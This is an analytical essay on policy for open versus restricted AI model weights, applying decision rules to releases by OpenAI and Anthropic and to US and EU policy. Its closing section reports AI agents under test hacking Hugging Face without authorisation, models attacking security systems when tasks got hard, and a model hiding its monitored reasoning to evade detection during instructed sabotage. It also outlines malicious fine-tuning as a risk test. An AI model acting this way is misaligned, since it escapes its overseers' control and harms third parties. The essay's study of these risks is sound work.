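Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because of the danger of government abuse, and they suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They argue that many of their other measures help a government protect people without equally helping it threaten them. This is plausible for testing models and protecting whistleblowers, but it would be less so for a standing power to shut down AI development.

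*Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes such a power, which it calls an "off switch". It would let governments monitor frontier AI development, restrict it and, if necessary, halt it. MIRI argues that governments could build the switch without first agreeing that a halt is needed, and that an AI disaster might later persuade them to use it. The switch would preserve the option of a halt for people who fear extinction, but it would create the standing powers of control that worry people who fear tyranny. It would also work better against a few large data centres than against copies of published model weights on thousands of private computers.

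### Waiting for a smaller disaster

The blogger Scott Alexander defends waiting in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026, a month after the companies' open letter. He doubts that open weights will be sustainable in the long run, but he doesn't want AI safety advocates to fight for a ban now. He thinks governments neglect approaching threats and then react strongly after the first serious harm. His examples include the attacks of 11 September 2001 and COVID. He concludes that advocates should use their limited influence to seek early action only when waiting for the first harm, which he calls the "first foreshock", would be too late.

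He argues that a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks criminal hacking does not meet it, because criminals might use open models to cause billions of dollars in damage, but the government would ban the models long before the internet collapsed. He thinks the same is probably true of bioterrorism. In a Wikipedia list of attacks by people outside governments, the median number of deaths is zero. He argues that AI would make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and he expects a ban as soon as an AI-assisted anthrax attack kills two people.

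Alexander also gives the strongest counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between those two points. He accepts this risk, but expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks hacking alone will probably alarm people enough.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this reply matters. Going from twice to about a thousand times as deadly takes nine doublings. If each takes two months, the warning period lasts 18 months. If attempts occur independently about once every two years, the chance of no attempt in that time is e^(−0.75), or about 47%. If AI raises the rate to two attempts a year, the chance falls to about 5%. But an attack warns people about AI only if investigators discover that AI helped. If they do so in one case out of four, the chance of no warning returns to 47%.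 Alexander therefore needs attacks to become both more frequent and easy to trace.

Even a clear warning may come too late, because a ban would stop new releases but people could keep and share the weights they already had. If attackers take a year to prepare and use a model that makes them twice as deadly, then at the same pace of progress, the models that developers released just before the ban would make attackers 128 times as deadly. The ban would prevent the thousandfold increase, but the 128-fold models would remain available to anyone. Alexander doesn't answer this objection in the essay.

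The objection applies more strongly to biology than to hacking. Defenders can fix flaws that an old model finds, and Alexander expects closed models to stay about six months ahead of the best open ones, which would help defenders who can use them. But instructions for making a virus still work after a better model comes out.

Governments may also react more slowly than Alexander expects. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe how the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Those harms built up slowly, whereas Alexander's examples were sudden shocks. An anthrax attack would also be sudden, but political freedom could be lost gradually, so waiting for a foreshock could work for misuse and fail for concentrated power.

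Alexander's argument is partly tactical. He is advising a small movement that he thinks would lose a fight over open weights and damage its other causes. A government that could impose a ban doesn't face that problem, so it can't adopt his conclusion without also deciding that the risk is acceptable. He gives a further reason to accept the risk, which is that open models may let people own their AI instead of depending on a few companies. He also thinks supporters of open models deserve a chance to show that defence can work.

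### What shared measures leave undecided

Both sides support collecting better evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals that would help governments identify and study AI risks, and Narayanan and Kapoor call for "evidence-seeking policies". But a policy on model weights can help gather one kind of evidence while hindering another. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that releasing weights lets more researchers study the risks but makes it harder to monitor how people use the models than if they were kept private.

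The cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Winter and Bullock describe it as concentrating on technologies that favour defence, to avoid a future in which governments or companies develop advanced AI in secret, centralised projects. Better protection against viruses or hackers would help whether model weights are open or private, and it needn't give anyone more control over AI. But a model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so accepting defensive acceleration doesn't settle whether to publish it.

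Narayanan and Kapoor support screening orders for synthetic DNA, and so do Hendrycks and colleagues, who cite it as a model for safeguards on AI. Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and refuse to supply known pathogens. It is unknown how many attackers would get past screening, for instance by designing a sequence that isn't on any list.

Measures like these can still change which policy wins. Suppose that screening raises the misuse payoff of open release from 0 to 25 and that of restricted access from 60 to 65. Open release then wins under maximin, because its worst payoff is now 25 while restricted access still has a worst payoff of 10. The break-even line for expected value moves from 9p = 3 + 4q to 7p = 3 + 4q, so open release also wins on expected value over a wider range of probabilities.

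Suppose instead that stronger courts and whistleblower protection raise the abuse payoff of restricted access from 10 to 40 and that of open release from 80 to 82. Minimax regret then switches to restricted access, whose largest regret falls to 42, against 60 for open release. With both improvements, maximin favours restricted access and minimax regret favours open release, as in the original table. But the largest regret falls from 60 to 40 for open release and from 70 to 42 for restricted access, so choosing the wrong policy would do less damage. Governments can make both improvements before they agree on what to do about weights.

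*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiered release, which applies directly to a model's weights. The proposal responds to the lack of a common standard among developers and countries for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration describes a mandatory version in its *policy approaches*, in which developers would widen access gradually while evaluating the effects of each stage.

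Under these proposals, someone still has to decide how much safety a developer must demonstrate. If the standard is near-certainty, few capable models will reach the open tier, and the system will work like a ban. If passing a short set of tests is enough, it will work like open release with a delay. The assessment may also be one-sided if it covers the dangers of publishing the model but not those of exclusive control, which tests of the model alone wouldn't reveal.

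A model can also become more dangerous after it passes. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that users can remove the safeguards from open weights, train the model on dangerous material, and find ways to make it more capable than it was during testing. A regulator can respond by moving the model back to an earlier stage, but only if the developer hasn't yet published the weights.

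## Decision rules in actual releases and official policies

A developer has to look for dangers before it publishes a model's weights. OpenAI did this in August 2025, before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models.

### Testing gpt-oss against a capable attacker

Developers had usually estimated the danger of an open model by checking how often it refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures only the released version, which attackers can retrain. The OpenAI researchers therefore retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

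They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and it remained as capable as before. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges and blocked the websites that contained the solutions.

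They then compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices make known biological threats.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In hacking, retraining hardly helped. The model scored below o3 on the competition challenges, and without hints neither model could break into any of the simulated networks. Most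 of the retrained model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological risk but would not significantly advance what the most capable models could do. They say these findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The researchers may have overestimated or underestimated the added risk. They didn't retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do, but a real attacker with better data might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

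### Why a worst-case test isn't maximin

"Worst-case" in the paper's title refers to the attacker. Maximin compares the worst outcome of each policy, whereas Wallace and colleagues mainly made a marginal comparison, measuring how much the release would add to the models attackers could already get. They gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do little about an open model once it is out.

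In the original worked example, if existing open models already give attackers nearly everything they need, the payoff of restricted access under misuse falls from 60 to 5.

| Option | Calm | Misuse | Abuse by those in control | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 5 |
| Restricted access | 70 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 70 |

The marginal harm of open release is the 5-point gap in the misuse column. Maximin still selects restricted access, because its worst outcome scores 5 and open release's scores 0, and it would do so even if the gap were a hundredth of a point. Minimax regret selects open release by a wide margin. A developer who publishes a model because it adds little to the existing danger is therefore not following maximin.

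OpenAI also did not carry out a full regret analysis. Its tests bear on only one entry in the table, the regret of open release under misuse. The Preparedness Framework covered biology, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, and Wallace and colleagues tested the first two. They did not assess whether a developer or government might abuse its control of AI. Including that danger would probably have strengthened the case for open release.

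The decision also fits robust satisficing, since gpt-oss stayed below a fixed danger level and added little beyond rival models. Because gpt-oss passed both tests, the decision doesn't show which one OpenAI would have followed if the results had conflicted. They could easily conflict. If ten developers each publish a model that lowers the misuse payoff by 5 points compared with the one before, every release looks harmless by the marginal test, but together they lower it by 50 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend considering absolute risk too.

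### Withholding a model or only some of its functions

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million of free use.

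Anthropic's stated reason was that similar capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that defenders needed to fix their software first. It wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. When it later expanded the project, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. On 6 October it opened a larger programme in which security professionals can apply for three tiers of access.

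This is staged access, and several rules support it. In the earlier example, staged access was the best choice under both maximin and minimax regret. If its misuse payoff were 50 instead of 35, it would also have the highest expected value for the official who put misuse at 40% and abuse at 10%, with 64 points against 60 for restricted access and 58 for open release. Sunstein's argument for keeping options open also supports it, since Anthropic can still widen access later. The decision alone doesn't show which of these rules, if any, Anthropic used.

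When it announced the project, Anthropic discussed criminals and hostile states but did not assess whether the company itself, one of its partners or the US government might abuse a tool that few others have. It had talked to US officials about the model's offensive and defensive uses, and it argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Anyone worried about concentrated power would want to know what limits those officials face. Anthropic did suggest that an independent body might eventually take over such projects, which would at least mean that one company no longer made all the decisions.

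OpenAI restricted some functions of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. It went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow.

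OpenAI justified releasing Astra by saying that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This sets a threshold, as robust satisficing does, and accepts some remaining risk. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards may stop some of the requests Astra doesn't refuse. An official who considered only the worst possible misuse would have withheld the model.

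OpenAI planned for severe cyber harm from malicious users and from unauthorised actions by the model. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the launch summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), assesses abuse by the company, a government or the privileged testers. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work.

### How much time a restriction can buy

These restrictions work only until attackers can get something similar elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber performance. In his statement for Anthropic on open weights, Amodei likewise writes that distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

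If the institute's figures applied to Mythos Preview, an open model with comparable hacking skills would appear between early August and early November 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was a large jump and rivals may find it harder to copy than an ordinary improvement.

In the baseline of Commey's simulation, defenders take five months on average to put protection in place. If they finish at a steady rate, the share who are ready after t months is 1 − e^(−t/5), or about 55% after four months and 75% after seven. But operators of hospitals or water plants may be much slower. If they take two years on average, only 15% would be ready after four months and 25% after seven. How much staged access reduces harm from misuse therefore depends heavily on how much harm attackers can do through the slowest defenders.

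A short gap also limits the danger of concentrated power. A company whose rivals catch up within months can't rely on its lead for long, and neither can a government that depends on that company. The exception is a lead so useful that the company or government can entrench itself before rivals catch up.

### The American choice to wait and watch

The gap determines how quickly a government would have to act. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recognised this two years earlier in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report President Biden had ordered in October 2023. The report calls the gap the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and open models matching it. NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond,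 and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently.

NTIA wanted the government to keep a list of dangers, including unlikely ones. For each danger, officials would choose measurable warning signs, the level at which they would consider stepping in, and possible responses. They would also test the best closed models, since these show what open models may soon be able to do. This closely resembles the adaptive plan that RAND designed for the California water agency.

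The advice also relies on option value. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* says the government should keep the option of restricting some classes of weights in future. NTIA adds that a ban would have made it harder to gather evidence, because fewer researchers could have studied the models. But it accepts that restrictions work best before a capability appears in an open model, and that evidence of danger might arrive only after a dangerous model has been released.

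The plan therefore depends on how fast officials can act. They would have to notice a new capability in a closed model, agree that it is too dangerous to publish, and put a restriction into effect, all within about four to seven months if the British figures are a guide. NTIA wrote in 2024 that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks.

NTIA considered part of the risk of concentrated power. One benefit it lists for open weights is that they take control of the AI market away from a few large developers. This covers much less than the whole risk, because a company can dominate a market without threatening anyone's political freedom.

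By July 2026 the American debate had turned to China. Around the time that companies published their letter supporting open weights, TechRadar reported that the White House had accused Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, of large-scale theft from US companies. Amodei referred to reports that some officials were considering banning US businesses from using Chinese open models. Such a ban would select models by origin, which is a poor guide to how useful they are to an attacker. Amodei objects that it would do nothing about misuse, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He also says the Trump administration has recently moved towards safety testing of capable models, which would be closer to NTIA's approach because the results could decide what happens to each model.

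### Precaution in the European Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) mentions the precautionary principle. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. According to the Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

Companies that sign the Code recognise the importance of precaution where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. The one practical consequence the Code draws is that they should consider current trends in AI research and adoption when they identify risks. In terms of Steel's tripod, this lowers the standard of evidence for listing a risk but doesn't specify any precaution.

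The next step looks more like a pass mark than maximin. Each company defines risk levels, explains which it considers acceptable, and adds safeguards if a model fails its criteria. The effort must be proportionate to the risk, as in the version of the precautionary principle that the Commission adopted in 2000. Probabilities also matter again. Where the Code's list of risks is unclear, companies are to interpret it in light of how likely and severe a harm is, and they must estimate when their models will reach higher risk levels.

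The Code also allows a marginal comparison, with some protection against risk building up over many small steps. A company can skip independent testing if its model is about as safe as a reference model. But the reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have passed a full assessment, and the company must know enough about how that model works. A rival's newer model doesn't qualify merely because attackers can download it.

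The Code addresses concentrated power more explicitly than the other policies and decisions described here. It includes "concentration of power" among the examples that companies must draw on when they list possible risks. But it names four risks that every company must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company must fully assess concentrated power only if it decides that its own model creates a serious risk of this kind, and few companies have an incentive to reach that conclusion.

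### The industry letter and Anthropic's answer

The companies that signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They also argue that relying on a few closed models weakens competition, locks customers into one provider and means that a single failure can affect a great many people. They discuss cyberattacks but not biological weapons. Their worries about concentrated power are mostly about the market power of AI providers, and they don't mention the possibility that a company or government might use AI to take over a country.

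The signatories want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Like Kapoor and Narayanan's test, this standard puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. Both are weak when the first demonstrated harm could be a catastrophe.

Amodei's main concern is concentrated power in the hands of authoritarian governments. He fears they will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. His secondary concern is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they don't reliably do what people intend. He thinks open weights matter little to the first concern, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret, but he accepts that open models may carry a higher risk of misuse or misalignment.

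He agrees with the letter about competition and customers' control, but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worries that an attacker could use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions. He also wants to stop China from buying advanced chips and to deter large-scale distillation.

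Tests can help settle the dispute about attackers and defenders. They can't show whether controls on chips and distillation would leave too much power with American companies or the American government, a danger that Amodei's statement doesn't discuss. So he and the signatories could agree on every test result and still disagree about who is likely to abuse AI.

Both sides also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Anthropic sells closed models, and the measures it supports against China would hold back some of its competitors. But Amodei opposes a ban that would shield US developers from Chinese competition. The interests of some signatories are less clear. Google and OpenAI joined although they offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported.

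These interests make the stated reasons weaker evidence of the rule behind a decision, though an argument can be sound even if the person making it profits from it. Stronger evidence would be a case in which following the stated rule was clearly expensive. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos Preview from most customers. But it planned to charge participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and the project brought it closer to some of the world's largest companies, so it's hard to say what the decision cost.

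### An attack from inside a developer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for download. OpenAI says the agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week later.

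The worked example needs another column for this attack, covering AI that acts without authorisation. The attack doesn't fit the misuse column, because no outsider had obtained the models for an attack, or the abuse column, because nobody at OpenAI was trying to gain power. Suppose open release and restricted access both score −50 in the new column, because the harm happens inside the developer before anyone decides about release. The two options then tie under maximin, since each has a worst payoff of −50. Minimax regret still selects open release, because equal scores add no regret.

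The scores may not be equal. Open release would let people run similar agents without the developer's monitoring. Restricted access might leave outside defenders without a comparable model when a developer's agents attack them. In either case, the table leaves out the most useful options, because they concern how developers train and test models. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, isolated its test systems more thoroughly and increased its monitoring.

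OpenAI then tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems when a hacking task was too hard. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI also found that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning the company monitors, and that it can sometimes avoid detection when testers instruct it to carry out sabotage. If a future model carried out such sabotage without instructions, keeping its weights private would not protect outsiders, and the developer might again be slow to notice.
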